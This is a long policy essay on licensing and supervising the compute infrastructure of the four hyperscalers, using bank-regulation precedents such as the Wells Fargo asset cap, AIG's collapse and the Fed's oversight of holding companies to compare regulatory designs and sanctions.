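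The Fed's duty to rely on other regulators' work limits these powers, and the Fed must consult the regulator of a bank, securities dealer or insurer before examining that company. *Updated Statement of Supervisory Operating Principles* (Guynn and Williams, 2026), a memo to Fed staff, applies the duty strictly to most banks that have another main supervisor. Under the memo, Fed examiners should not examine such a bank themselves unless they cannot reasonably rely on that supervisor, for example because it withholds information. It is not enough that they would have done the examination differently.

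The duty works only if someone has examined the subject. The Federal Reserve's *Guidance for the Consolidated Supervision of Domestic Bank Holding Companies*, written for large and complex groups, has the Fed lead an examination of governance or internal audit if the subject is outside every other supervisor's remit, or if the responsible supervisor does not examine it in a reasonable time. A compute regulator would need this fallback more often, since no other agency examines AI training. It could accept another examiner's report where that examiner had tested the same thing, and otherwise carry out its own inspection after a fixed period, say 60 days.

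American bank regulators have also been raising the standard examiners must meet before demanding changes. Under the Fed memo, examiners can issue a Matter Requiring Attention on safety grounds only if the weakness creates "a significant probability of significant harm" to the firm's financial condition, or has already caused such harm. The OCC and the FDIC adopted a higher standard of their own in August, according to PwC's *OCC and FDIC MRA standards and Iran sanctions* (2026). Law360's *Feds Urged To Nix Bank Examiner Limits Over AI Cyber Risks* reported that the Senate Banking Committee's leading Democrat asked regulators to scrap such limits because they could obstruct oversight of risks that AI makes worse.

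A test of financial harm would be wrong for a compute licence, whatever its merits for banks. If a thief copied a dangerous model from Alphabet, Alphabet's accounts might hardly change, and the people at risk would be outside the company. An inspector should be able to order a company to fix a weakness because of the harm it could do to anyone.

Guynn and Williams also tell examiners to accept a bank's internal audit as proof that it has fixed a problem, unless the auditors are weak or have not checked the fix. A compute regulator could save time by doing the same for minor faults. It should still retest the systems that protect model weights or record training runs itself, because the internal auditors work for the parent.

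### Bank examiners at Amazon

Banks buy many of their computer systems from outside companies. When a bank hires another company to perform a covered service, the Bank Service Company Act, as codified in the U.S. Code, lets regulators examine that work as though the bank were doing it on its own premises. The bank must tell its regulator about the arrangement within 30 days. The suppliers that regulators can examine include data storage companies, according to Chambers' *Cybersecurity 2026* (2026).

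In April 2019, Fed examiners visited an Amazon site in Virginia. The Wall Street Journal reported the visit that August, citing people familiar with it, and Singh (2019) summarised its report for Reuters. The examiners looked at Amazon's backup systems and its ability to withstand failures. Amazon let them read some documents on its own laptops, but they could not take anything away. When officials later asked for more documents, Amazon wanted to know how the Fed would store its data, who would have access and for how long, according to Banking Dive.

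The examiners came from the Fed's Richmond branch, which also supervised Capital One, according to American Banker's *Fed's examination of the cloud; lawmakers seek meeting with CapOne, Amazon*. Around the time of the visit, a former Amazon employee was taking Capital One's customer data from Amazon's cloud, apparently without the examiners' knowledge. This shows how little a single visit covers, but it would be unfair to conclude much more, since the breach depended on a mistake by Capital One and the examiners had come to look at backups.

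The Journal's sources described the visit as the start of continuing oversight. But that November the Journal reported that the Fed was still considering whether to start examining banks' data storage suppliers, according to Perkins Coie's *The Federal Reserve Is Considering Oversight of Data Storage TSPs*. Jelena McWilliams, then the FDIC's chair, said her agency had limited ability to examine outside suppliers. So although the Act had given regulators wide powers for decades, they hesitated to use them on a company as large as Amazon.

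The federal banking agencies have since been firmer with the companies that run small banks' main account systems. In September 2026 the Fed, the OCC and the FDIC announced how they would choose which of these suppliers to examine, looking at openness with customers, contract terms and the state of their technology. The agencies may also take action directly against a supplier, according to The Paypers' *The Federal Reserve, FDIC, OCC clarify bank core provider oversight*. At the same time they proposed giving banks more freedom to judge supplier risks for themselves, as Mondaq's *US Federal Banking Agencies Propose Revised Third-Party Risk Management Guidance* (2026) explained. They set a 16 November deadline for comments.

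A compute licence should copy the rule that inspectors can examine a service no matter who performs it. If Microsoft Corporation ran the login system for a licensed Azure subsidiary, inspectors could examine it as though the subsidiary ran it, even under a subsidiary-only design. The same would apply to chip purchasing, software updates and security monitoring.

The rule would not reach the group's AI laboratory, because the laboratory is a customer of the data-centre arm and performs no service for it. Similarly, bank examiners can ask Amazon how it protects a bank's files, but the Act gives them no reason to ask what Amazon's researchers are training. Britain's new scheme for cloud suppliers, which *UK Regulators Put Big Cloud Under Bank-Style Oversight* (PYMNTS, 2026) compares to bank supervision, also covers only the services they sell to financial firms.

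### Supervising AI developers

Regulators could supervise the laboratory directly. In *The Case for Supervising Frontier AI Developers*, on the blog of the research organisation GovAI, Peter Wills argues that governments should treat developers of the most advanced models somewhat as they treat banks. Supervision in this sense gives regulators wide access to information and discretion over how to act on it.

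The argument for supervision is that detailed rules may be wrong or out of date when they take effect, because many of the most serious risks from AI are still speculative and the technology changes quickly. A supervisor can begin by learning, and impose requirements later if evidence shows they are needed. The law would prohibit a specified activity, such as training a model with more than a set amount of computing power, unless the developer accepted supervision. The developer would then file regular reports on its work, tests and safety measures. Supervisors could ask for more documents, sit in on internal meetings and interview staff at any level.

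At first, inspectors might only pass good safety practices from one company to another. If they found a serious danger, they could delay a release, require changes to a model or, in extreme cases, revoke a licence. They would also learn about unannounced models that a company used internally, which customers and journalists usually cannot find out about.

In a longer paper, *Regulatory Supervision of Frontier AI Developers*, Wills argues that governments should use supervision only where no other kind of regulation would work, where the goal matters enough to justify giving officials so much discretion, and where supervision could achieve that goal. Wills thinks frontier AI meets all three conditions.

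Some supporters also want each company to have a dedicated team that supervises it for years and receives information continuously instead of arriving for an annual inspection. They argue that companies learn to satisfy predictable checks, that outsiders need a long time to understand a complicated company, and that danger can develop between visits. The last point is stronger for AI, because a developer may use a new model in its own research months before releasing it.

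The main obstacle to dedicated inspection teams is cost, so governments usually reserve them for a few companies whose failure would be very damaging. In 2014 the Fed had a team of about 15 to 20 people for each of the eight largest American bank holding companies. Twenty people for each of the four hyperscalers, at an assumed $300,000 a person, would cost $24 million a year, which the government could recover through licence fees. Not all of them would have to work at the data centres. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission stations inspectors at reactors, where much of the danger is physical, but British bank supervisors work mostly from their own offices.

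A more basic objection is that hyperscalers are not like banks. In *Clinical supervision*, a speech given as head of Britain's prudential regulator, Sam Woods (2026) explained that supervisors watch banks so closely because a deposit is a debt of the bank itself, so the public depends on the health of the whole company. A factory inspector, by contrast, can check the product without worrying much about the manufacturer's balance sheet.

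Woods's account of banking supports close supervision of Amazon's data centres, its laboratory and the systems they share, but gives no reason to supervise the whole group, including the online shop. Cloud customers want the service to keep running, and the public wants nobody to misuse the chips, but neither interest depends directly on Amazon's grocery profits. Wills's proposal also covers less than the whole group, because it applies to developers. Oracle mainly hosts other companies' models, so the most useful supervisor there would often be the one supervising OpenAI.

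### Capture and trade secrets

Regulatory capture happens when officials start to serve the companies they oversee instead of the public. Woods thought the risk was unusually high in bank supervision, because supervisors deal constantly with able executives and share their interest in keeping the bank healthy. Wills accepts that the problem could be worse in AI, where companies know more than the government and pay much better.

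In 2009, the Federal Reserve Bank of New York asked David Beim, a finance professor at Columbia, to review its supervision. Beim found that staff were too deferential to the banks and reluctant to speak up internally. The New York Fed had plenty of legal authority over the banking groups, so authority alone does not make officials willing to use it.

Regulators have several partial remedies. They can move supervisors to another company at least every five years, make them wait before taking a job with a company they supervised, and involve more than one agency in the work. But rotation loses some of the knowledge that dedicated teams exist to build, and a long waiting period may put off engineers who could earn more elsewhere. Horizontal reviews also help, because they expose a team that too readily accepts one company's explanations to those of other companies. The Fed has become less willing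 to run them. Under the 2026 memo, the teams that supervise its largest banks can run such reviews only if a senior official decides that the benefits outweigh the costs.

Supporters reply that less intensive inspection does not avoid the problem, because an inspector who comes once a year depends even more on what the company chooses to show. This is a fair answer about missing information, but not about inspectors' sympathy for the company, which grows with contact. A compute law should therefore leave some decisions outside the supervisor's discretion. For example, it could require the regulator to publish a notice whenever a licensee failed to report a large training run, however good the licensee's reasons.

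Hyperscalers are also right to worry about trade secrets. A regulator that collected chip designs, network diagrams and lists of security faults from all four would become an obvious target for spies. In 2025 the OCC disclosed that an intruder had got into its email through a compromised service account and seen sensitive information about banks' finances. Wills warns of the same danger and treats good information security as a condition of supervising AI.

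Bank regulators now have a procedure that partly addresses it. The Federal Reserve's *Agencies issue joint statement on handling of highly sensitive information* (July 2026) allows examiners to read some material on site instead of copying it to government systems. They can also read it through the bank's own computers or accept a redacted version, according to Mondaq's *Banking Agencies Coordinate Handling Of Highly Sensitive Examination Information*. The bank has to flag the material first, and examiners can still keep a copy if a senior official agrees. The statement gives banks no rights enforceable in court.

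This is close to what Amazon granted in 2019, except that the regulator now decides. It would suit a compute licence well, because an inspector rarely needs to take a model's weights away to find out who can access them. But a company could alter a document after the inspector had read it. To guard against that, the inspector could take a cryptographic fingerprint of the file, a short code that changes if anybody edits the file and reveals nothing about its contents. The company would have to keep the original and produce it on request.

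### AIG and the investment banks

AIG was one of the world's largest insurers in 2008. American states supervised its insurance companies, but a separate subsidiary, AIG Financial Products, sold credit default swaps, contracts under which AIG would pay if somebody else's debts went bad. At the end of 2007 these contracts covered about $527 billion of debt, including about $78 billion of complex securities, many backed by risky mortgages. As those securities lost value, AIG's trading partners demanded collateral it could not find. The Fed agreed to lend it up to $85 billion in September 2008, and the government's total commitment later reached about $182 billion.

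State insurance departments had no authority over the swaps business, but a federal agency did have authority over the parent, so the danger of inspecting only licensed subsidiaries does not fully explain the case. Because AIG owned a small savings bank, the Office of Thrift Supervision (OTS), which supervised savings banks and their owners, was responsible for the group. John Reich, its director in September 2008, later told the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission, which investigated the crisis for Congress, that even then he had no idea how large the swap liability was. His acting successor, Scott Polakoff, told senators in 2009 that the agency should have made AIG stop selling the swaps earlier.

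The OTS's job had grown out of protecting savings banks, and its staff had little experience of a global derivatives business. AIG's savings bank was tiny compared with the rest of the group, so an examiner who asked mainly whether the parent might harm it could miss a business that threatened everyone else. A compute regulator could repeat this mistake under any of the three designs. If the law let inspectors question Alphabet's laboratory only when it endangered the data-centre arm, they could not investigate a reckless training run that posed no danger to the data centres.

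The licensed companies can also be part of the problem, as they were at AIG. Its life insurers lent out securities and invested much of the cash they received in mortgage bonds, which lost billions of dollars. The states had full authority over those insurers and did not prevent the losses.

The SEC tried to cover a similar gap by agreement. Its authority applied mainly to the investment banks' securities dealers, not to their parents. From 2004 it ran a voluntary programme for the five largest investment banks, Bear Stearns, Goldman Sachs, Lehman Brothers, Merrill Lynch and Morgan Stanley. The parents let the SEC examine them and their unregulated affiliates. In return, the dealers could use in-house risk models to calculate their capital requirements, which generally lowered them. The programme also helped the firms satisfy a European demand that some regulator supervise each group as a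 whole.

The New York Times reported in October 2008 that the SEC had assigned seven people to examine the parent companies, whose groups had more than $4 trillion in assets. Bear Stearns met the programme's capital standard almost until it collapsed in March 2008. Its cash and easily sold assets fell from about $18 billion to $2 billion in four days. The SEC's inspector general later found that staff had noticed warning signs at the firm, including its heavy investment in mortgages and its high debts, but had not made it reduce either. SEC managers disputed parts of the inspector general's report.

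Christopher Cox, the SEC's chairman, closed the programme in September 2008, concluding that "voluntary regulation does not work". He blamed the firms' freedom to leave at any time. By then none of the five remained an independent investment bank outside the Fed's supervision, so the programme had little left to supervise. Its small staff was probably as great a weakness as its voluntary terms, and a statute would not have fixed that. But an examiner is in a weak position to ask a firm to give up profitable business if the firm can end the examination.

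### Microsoft's security and the edge of a cloud approval

In 2023 hackers linked to China read email that Microsoft hosted for senior American officials and others. The Cyber Safety Review Board, a group of government and industry experts that advised the Department of Homeland Security, traced the failure to Microsoft's corporate practice in an April 2024 report and called for an overhaul of the company's security culture.

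Microsoft lacked some protections that other large cloud companies had. It had connected an acquired company's laptop to its own network without properly checking it. It also took months to correct its public explanation of the intrusion after realising it was wrong. The Board wanted Microsoft's chief executive and directors to take charge of the reform, publish a plan and consider putting security work ahead of new features.

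No manager of a single data centre could have made those decisions. The faults lay in how the parent bought companies, ran shared systems and set priorities, so an inspector confined to the buildings could have found physical security in order. This is the best evidence that a security inspection has to reach beyond the data-centre arm. Microsoft also responded at group level. It accepted the findings, and in 2024 it began tying part of senior executives' pay to security.

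But the Board also shows that a government can sometimes investigate a parent without supervising it. It had no power to issue subpoenas, but Microsoft cooperated. Cooperation was easier to get after a public embarrassment than it would be during a routine inspection. The arrangement ended in January 2025, when the department dismissed the Board's members while they were investigating attacks on telephone companies.

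The government's ordinary check on cloud security is narrower. The Federal Risk and Authorization Management Program, or FedRAMP, lets federal agencies share one security review of a cloud service instead of each carrying out its own. The company defines an "authorization boundary" around the systems that provide the service and handle federal data. An accredited assessor, which the company usually pays, tests the controls inside the boundary. The company must describe outside connections and services, but the approval covers only the service.

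Limiting a FedRAMP assessment to a set boundary makes sense for an agency that wants to know whether it can store files in a cloud service. It is less useful for inspecting a group's own training runs, which may use different machines in the same building and contain no federal data. An inspector could safely reuse a FedRAMP assessor's work on matters such as locks and backups, then check separately who can change the shared software and which machines the boundary leaves out. After the Microsoft case, the Review Board recommended special FedRAMP reviews of approved services following especially serious incidents. Those reviews could trace a fault further than a routine assessment, but they would happen after the damage.

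### Embedded evaluators and the White House accord

On 12 September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published *We Must Pace the Frontier*, in which he committed the company to giving access to embedded evaluators, outside specialists who work within it. Sam Altman pledged that OpenAI would do the same, as the news agency ANI reported in *Sam Altman, Elon Musk endorse Dario Amodei's suggestion to slow pace of AI development*.

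On 29 September President Trump and the heads of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. It calls for internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, according to the Associated Press's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*. The accord is voluntary and nobody can enforce it in court, though Trump described it as "morally binding". The Federal Trade Commission can act against companies that deceive the public, so a company might face a case for lying about its audits, but it would not face one merely for having weak controls.

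The six signatories were Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. Of the four hyperscalers, Google signed but Amazon, Microsoft and Oracle did not. The accord leaves out the companies that hold many of the records of other developers' training runs. An evaluator inside OpenAI could learn what a run was for, but might have to rely on OpenAI's own account of how many of Oracle's chips the run used.

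Both steps began as promises, and the September announcements described future access, not completed audits. Trump said he would name someone to oversee the accord, and on 4 October he picked Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, to lead a "Super Intelligence Force". A regulator should not give a company credit for outside inspection until the company has supplied the names of the evaluators and auditors, the dates they started, the systems they could open and at least one published finding. These would be better evidence that the company was keeping its promises.

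A licence could also make the promised access harder to withdraw. It could require the parent to get the regulator's consent before dismissing an evaluator, and let the evaluator report to the regulator without the company's approval. The evaluator should be able to compare the laboratory's list of training runs with the data-centre operator's records, even when the operator belongs to another group.

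## Enforcing the licence without cutting off customers

If inspectors find that a hyperscaler has hidden a training run or left a login system open to intruders, the regulator must be able to make the group fix the problem. Revoking the licence would be the strongest sanction, but it would cut off the hospitals, banks and government offices that rent the same machines. Bank regulators have a similar problem with large banks, whose depositors are rarely to blame for the managers' mistakes. Regulators usually keep the bank open and restrict what its owner can do.

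### Sanctions against the rest of the group

A bank's own supervisor can fine the bank, order it to change its practices and limit its growth. In October 2024, the OCC capped the assets of Toronto-Dominion's two American banks after they failed to stop money laundering, but the Canadian parent could still expand elsewhere. When the OCC (2018) found failings in Wells Fargo's "enterprise-wide" compliance programme, its order named the bank and not the parent.

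The Fed can restrict the whole group because of one bank's failings. Under the rules in eCFR's *Financial Holding Companies*, a financial holding company must tell the Fed within 15 days of learning that one of its banks is no longer well capitalised or well managed. Once the Fed sends a formal notice, the company has 45 days to sign an agreement explaining how and when it will fix the problem. Until the problem is fixed, the Fed can limit the activities of any company in the group, and none of them can use the 1999 Act's wider powers to enter a new line of financial business or buy a financial company without the Fed's permission. The group's securities dealer could therefore lose a planned acquisition because of bad management at the bank.

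If the problem remains 180 days after the notice, the Fed can extend the deadline or order the company to sell its banks. The company can keep them by giving up the businesses that only financial holding companies may own, such as insurance underwriting.

Fewer large groups now face these limits because the Fed voted six to one to loosen its "well managed" test (Sullivan & Cromwell, 2025). Barr (2025) dissented, arguing that the change would make large banks less accountable.

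The Fed can order a parent company to sell a non-bank business that endangers its bank, even if the bank's rating is still good. Under the U.S. Code, the Fed must first give notice, offer a hearing and consult the bank's supervisor. The parent then chooses whether to give up the business or the bank, normally within 120 days. If it gives up the business, it can distribute the shares to its own shareholders instead of finding a buyer. A compute law could offer a similar choice to a hyperscaler whose AI laboratory endangered its data centres.

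### Wells Fargo's asset cap

In 2016 the public learned that Wells Fargo's staff had opened millions of accounts without customers' permission. That misconduct was in the bank, but in 2011 the Fed had acted against a non-bank subsidiary, Wells Fargo Financial, where sales pressure had led staff to steer customers into subprime loans and falsify those customers' incomes. In October 2016 the Fed's examiners told the parent's board that the causes of the two scandals were "extremely similar".

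The Fed had known about weak risk controls at Wells Fargo for years. *The Real Wells Fargo* (2020), a report by the Democratic staff of the House Financial Services Committee, describes a private agreement of November 2013 that required the parent to fix nine areas. The Fed rejected the parent's first risk plan, approved another in December 2014 and was still complaining a year later. It lowered several of the group's grades in 2016 but left the overall rating unchanged because it found no comparable weakness in the management of financial risk. The staff concluded that private letters had let the problems continue for five years.

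On 2 February 2018, Janet Yellen's last working day as chair, the Fed made its displeasure public. The Federal Reserve's *Order to Cease and Desist* (2018) bound the parent, Wells Fargo & Company, which had consented to it. It relied partly on the source-of-strength duty, telling the parent's directors to use the company's money and managers to make the bank obey earlier orders from its own regulators. It also required:

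- a plan for better oversight by the board, within 60 days;
- a plan for controlling compliance and operational risks across the group, also within 60 days;
- an outside review of the results by 30 September 2018, and a second one after the changes had become routine;
- a progress report every quarter.

The group could not grow beyond its size at the end of 2017 until the Fed had accepted the plans and the first review. The Los Angeles Times' *Fed caps growth at Wells Fargo over sham accounts, other consumer abuses* (2018) put that size at $1.95 trillion in assets. The Fed measured compliance by averaging the group's assets over two quarters, so a brief rise would not break the cap if assets had been low enough in the previous quarter. Every director had to sign the order, and Wells Fargo agreed to replace four of them by the end of the year. The bank could keep taking deposits and making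 loans, according to the Federal Reserve's *Responding to widespread consumer abuses and compliance breakdowns by Wells Fargo* (2018).

Estimates of the profit Wells Fargo lost because of its asset cap grew over time. By August 2020 it had missed about $4 billion, according to an estimate reported by Banking Dive, which assumed that its assets would otherwise have grown at the industry's average rate. Levitt (2025), in *Wells Fargo executives plot life after $36 billion punishment*, put the figure at more than $36 billion after seven years, based on the growth of its large competitors and its own profit margins. By June 2025 the estimate was $39 billion, according to InvestmentNews' *Fed ends Wells Fargo's asset cap restriction, opening long-blocked path to growth* (2025). These figures may be too high, because they assume that a bank in the middle of a scandal would have grown as fast as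 its rivals. But they leave out spending on regulatory problems, which the chief executive put at $2 billion to $2.5 billion a year, according to The Daily Upside's *Unchained Wells Fargo Heads into 2026 with Fresh Momentum*.

According to *Wells Fargo's seven-year freeze sees rivals surge ahead* (2025), the bank's rivals meanwhile increased their assets by 18.5% to 141.8%. The Federal Reserve (2025) lifted the asset cap on 3 June 2025 but kept the rest of the order in place until the second outside review was complete. The Federal Reserve (2026) ended the order on 5 March 2026.

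### Why the cap lasted seven years

Executives had expected to finish by the end of 2018. Their first plans, submitted on 3 April, were so "materially incomplete" that Fed staff could not assess them. The Fed granted two extensions, received new plans in October and rejected those too in March 2019, partly because their timetables were impossible. Tim Sloan, the chief executive, resigned that month. His successor, Charles Scharf, arrived late in 2019, and the group submitted another plan in 2020. The Fed waited more than two years for a plan it could accept.

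Carrying out the plan took longer still. Wells Fargo had more than 200,000 employees in about 4,000 locations, and nobody had a reliable list of what could go wrong. One manager investigating a customer's complaint found a pile of unopened deposit bags in a branch closet. The bank had no adequate system for making sure staff processed them. Wells Fargo hired thousands of people to map and repair its procedures. It also spent months agreeing with the Fed on what "adopt and implement" meant in the order.

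The size of the penalty got the parent's attention but did not make the managers competent. Democratic staff of the House Financial Services Committee found that some leaders concentrated on getting the cap lifted instead of repairing the controls. The committee's Republican staff also blamed management for incomplete plans and missed deadlines. Federal Financial Analytics' *Wells shed its asset cap — but it isn't clear why* quotes the banking consultant Karen Petrou, who blamed the Fed. She argued that it should have imposed something harsher if Wells Fargo was still breaking the order, and lifted the cap sooner if it was not. Her criticism is fair for the first two years, when the Fed threatened further action after each bad plan but did not tighten the cap. It is less convincing for the years of repairs, since the bank would not have mapped its procedures any faster under a harsher penalty.

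An earlier, narrower sanction worked much better. In 2016 Wells Fargo twice failed a review of its plan for an orderly bankruptcy, and the Fed barred it from some acquisitions and from setting up new international units. It submitted an acceptable plan within months. The bank only had to fix a document, which a small team could rewrite, whereas the 2018 order required the whole company to change how it worked. A compute regulator should therefore pair a growth freeze with a fixed list of repairs, and say in advance how inspectors will test each one.

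The cap also harmed Wells Fargo's customers. When the government started emergency lending to small businesses in 2020, the bank calculated that it could lend only $10 billion before reaching the cap. Its customers competed for loans at other banks while it negotiated with the Fed. The Fed soon exempted these loans from the cap, but Wells Fargo had arranged only about $120 million of them when the first $349 billion of government money ran out.

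Senator Elizabeth Warren and Representative Maxine Waters did not accept that the repairs were finished. In a letter released by House Financial Services Committee Democrats, they asked the Fed to reverse its decision and publish its reasons. Such disputes are hard to settle because examinations are secret. A compute regulator could publish each test result without revealing how the security systems work.

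### The trouble with revocation

When a bank fails, the FDIC can often move its deposits to another bank over a weekend. A cloud customer's systems are much harder to move, because its software may depend on services that only one company sells. Copying a site's 200,000 terabytes of customers' files, the amount assumed earlier for the shutdown fund, would take about 18 and a half days over a link running constantly at a terabit per second. A hospital would then have to test its records system on the new machines before doctors could rely on it.

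The customers would also need another provider to move to. Siddharth Vij of the University of Georgia estimated that the cap cost Wells Fargo 2.2% of aggregate bank deposits, according to InsuranceNewsNet's *What's next for Wells Fargo as asset cap penalty ends* (2025). Other banks could easily take those deposits, but rival clouds would need spare machines in the right country to take on new customers.

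A regulator that could only revoke the licence would probably never do so, and the hyperscalers would know it. Revoking permission for a single site is more realistic if its customers can be moved to the group's other sites. For faults that affect every site, the regulator needs lesser sanctions that it would be willing to use.

### Five lesser sanctions

| Sanction | Who bears most of the cost | Main weakness |
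|---|---|---|
| Freeze on new capacity | The parent, and customers waiting for machines | Weak in the first months |
| Ban on one class of workload | The group's AI developers | The group can rent machines elsewhere |
| Outside monitor | The parent, which pays the fees | Finds faults but cannot repair them |
| Temporary manager | The parent, which loses control of the arm | Cannot run systems that the parent keeps |
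| Forced sale | The parent and its shareholders | Takes years, with few possible buyers |

A freeze on new capacity would hurt a hyperscaler sooner than the asset cap hurt Wells Fargo, because cloud companies are growing faster. Suppose a data-centre arm planned to add 100 megawatts at the start of every month and would earn $10 million a year from each megawatt. A three-month freeze would cost it $500 million of revenue, and a year-long freeze would cost $6.5 billion, because the missing capacity would grow every month. Microsoft would also have to pay rent on new buildings it could not switch on, because it has already signed the leases.

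The regulator should define the freeze in terms of computing power, because a limit in megawatts would let the arm expand by replacing old chips with faster ones. The limit should also count capacity that the parent rents from other companies. To protect customers, the freeze could apply first to the group's own use, leaving the arm free to add machines for hospitals or emergency services. The licence should contain that exception from the start, so that the regulator and the company don't have to negotiate it during an emergency such as a pandemic.

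A **ban on one class of workload** could stop the group's largest training runs while ordinary hosting continued. India's central bank imposed a similar restriction on HDFC Bank in December 2020 after repeated technical failures. It stopped HDFC from launching new digital products and issuing credit cards to new customers, but existing customers kept their accounts and cards. It allowed new cards again in August 2021 and removed the remaining limits in March 2022. A training ban would be easy to check from the arm's usage records, but the group's laboratory could continue training on a rival's machines unless the ban also bound the parent.

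An **outside monitor** would watch the repairs for the regulator at the company's expense. When regulators required Wells Fargo to have an independent consultant, Grant Thornton, review its sales practices, the bank withheld board minutes and some of the chief executive's emails, citing legal privilege. The federal consumer regulator later wrote that this had affected the review. A hyperscaler's monitor would need a right to see the parent's board papers, with a judge to settle disputes about legal advice.

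A **temporary manager** would replace the arm's executives while the machines kept running. In January 2019 the European Central Bank appointed temporary administrators to run Banca Carige, an Italian bank most of whose directors had resigned, and the bank stayed open. Appointing a temporary manager works when the arm's own managers are the problem. If the fault is in the parent's login service, the new manager can repair it only with the code and staff that the ring-fence is meant to provide.

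A forced sale would be the slowest option. Only another hyperscaler could easily run a worldwide cloud, and a sale to one would leave customers with even less choice. Giving the shares to the parent's shareholders would avoid that, but in Oracle's case Larry Ellison would then hold a large stake in both companies, so the regulator might have to limit his votes. The 120 days that banking law allows would be far too short. A 2024 law gave the Chinese company ByteDance 270 days to sell TikTok's American business, but the deal closed only in January 2026, after several extensions. The app went offline in the United States for part of a weekend at the first deadline.

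### Plans for a parent's bankruptcy

Large banking groups also plan for the failure of the parent itself. In the largest American groups' resolution plans, only the parent enters bankruptcy, a strategy called "single point of entry".

Suppose a parent has raised $20 billion from shareholders and $30 billion by selling long-term bonds, and has put all $50 billion into its subsidiaries. The subsidiaries lose $25 billion. The parent absorbs the loss by cancelling some of the subsidiaries' debt to it, so they still have $25 billion of capital and can keep serving customers. The parent now has $25 billion of assets and owes $30 billion, so it files for bankruptcy. Its shareholders lose everything. The bondholders lose $5 billion, because they receive shares worth $25 billion in a new parent that takes over the subsidiaries.

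This works only if the subsidiaries have cash and their business partners don't leave. Lehman Brothers' London subsidiary relied on its parent for cash and failed the same day the parent went bankrupt in 2008. Many trading contracts also let the other side cancel if another company in the group went bankrupt. Large banks have since changed most of these contracts to delay cancellation, and secured support agreements commit the parent to send its subsidiaries money before it files for bankruptcy.

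The Fed and the FDIC can jointly reject a group's plan. If the group does not correct the plan, they can demand more capital or restrict the group's growth, and after two more years they can order it to sell businesses. In April 2016 they rejected the plans of five of the eight largest groups. Four corrected their plans by December, and the fifth, Wells Fargo, received the sanctions described above.

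No large American banking group has used the single-point strategy in a real failure. The Swiss authorities had prepared a similar plan for Credit Suisse, but in 2023 they chose to arrange its sale to UBS with government support, partly because they feared how carrying out the plan would affect markets. The plans are still useful, since preparing them shows groups which of their subsidiaries depend on one another. But a regulator should not assume that officials will follow one in a crisis.

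A data-centre arm's plan would need some of the same parts. It would list every system and contract that came from the parent, the staff who had to stay, and what the arm would pay to keep them. Landlords, electricity suppliers and lenders with claims on the chips would have to agree in advance not to cancel just because the parent was bankrupt, provided someone kept paying them. The plan would also specify which customers the arm would move or restore first and name a company that could take over operations.

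The plan would have to cover model weights too, which have no close equivalent in banking. If an AI laboratory's parent went bankrupt, the weights could be among the parent's most valuable assets, and its creditors would want to sell them to the highest bidder. The law should require the regulator's approval of any buyer and keep the weights under guard until the regulator decided. The arm would also need a plan for being cut off from its parent when both companies were financially sound, because a regulator might remove the parent's control after a security failure.

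### A breach caused by the parent

Suppose a licence requires the group to remove former employees' access to data centres within 24 hours. The parent company runs the login service. The data-centre arm's head of security discovers that 140 former employees of the parent can still control machines that store model weights, but only the parent's staff can delete their accounts. The following timetable is illustrative.

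| Day | What happens | Who decides |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | The arm blocks the accounts from its most sensitive machines and tells the regulator | The arm's head of security |
| 2 | The regulator sends a breach notice to both companies and gives the parent 48 hours to delete the accounts | The regulator's head of inspections |
| 4 | The parent deletes them, but needs to rewrite its software to prevent a repeat | The parent's head of technology |
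| 14 | The parent's directors sign a repair plan with dates and tests | The parent's board |
| 21 | The regulator accepts the plan | The head of inspections |
| 45 | The parent misses its first date, and the regulator freezes new capacity for the group's own use | The head of the agency |
| 75 | The regulator bans the group's largest training runs and appoints a monitor | The agency's board, after hearing the parent |
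| 120 | A temporary manager takes over the arm and moves it to a separate login system | The agency's board, with a court's approval |
| 240 | A hearing begins on whether the parent must sell the arm | An independent judge |

Ordinary customers would notice little before day 120, when they might have short interruptions as staff changed systems. The parent would have less time than a bank's owner, who gets 45 days to sign an agreement, because an intruder could use an open account at any moment. The parent could appeal at any stage, but the freeze would continue unless a court suspended it.

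If login records showed that someone was using one of the accounts to copy weights, the regulator should skip these steps. It could order the arm to disconnect the affected storage immediately, then hold a hearing for both companies within three days. The order should name the machines to be disconnected, so that a hospital with files in another building keeps its service.

Under a subsidiary-only design, the regulator could send the day 2 notice only to the arm, which cannot delete the accounts. It could fine the arm or freeze its growth and hope the parent responded, as it might well do if the cloud business earned much of the group's profit. But it could not order the parent's engineers to make the repair, make the parent's directors sign the plan or stop the parent's laboratory from renting machines elsewhere.

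The parent also needs to know how the sanctions end. When it reported a repair complete, inspectors would have 15 days to test the repair, for example by closing 50 dummy accounts and checking that each lost access within 24 hours. If the repair passed, the regulator would lift the freeze and the training ban within another five days. The monitor would stay for six months and repeat the test without warning.

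## Testing the designs on Amazon, Microsoft, Alphabet and Oracle

A regulator that can send notices only to the data-centre arm would have trouble with a fault in the parent's login service, but might do well against a customer who hides a training run behind several accounts. The table therefore rates each of the three designs separately against each of the four harms. "Strong" means that the regulator would probably learn of the problem and could order the right company to fix it. "Weak" means that it would probably miss the problem or have nobody useful to order, and "mixed" is in between. The ratings are judgements based on evidence about banks and cloud companies, since there is no compute licence to observe.

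| Harm | Subsidiary-only | Subsidiary-plus-parent-duties | Whole-group |
|---|---|---|---|
| A customer hides a training run | Strong: the arm has most of the records and can cut the customer off | Strong: inspectors also get a sales affiliate's documents | Strong, but adds little |
| The group hides its own run | Weak: inspectors rely on the group's description of the job | Strong, if the duty covers every large run | Strong, if inspectors know where to look |
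| A thief gets in through shared systems | Weak: the arm cannot repair the parent's systems | Mixed: strong only for the systems the licence covers | Strong |
| The parent starves the arm of money | Mixed: a prepaid fund covers closure but not daily security | Strong: the fund plus a contract to pay | Mixed, unless the law adds the same fund and contract |

### Defending the verdicts

Suppose the licence requires a report on any training run that uses 20,000 chips for a month, and a customer opens three accounts with 8,000 chips each. The arm's engineers can see that the three sets of machines constantly exchange data, and its billing staff may notice that one bank account pays for all of them. The regulator can order the arm to treat the accounts as one customer. Authority over the parent helps only if another company in the group holds the identity documents. None of the designs deals with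 a customer who rents 12,000 chips from Amazon and 12,000 from Oracle, because neither company can see the other's records. Training one model across two companies' sites is slower and harder, but to catch a customer who does it, the regulator would need to collect reports on customers well below the threshold and compare them itself.

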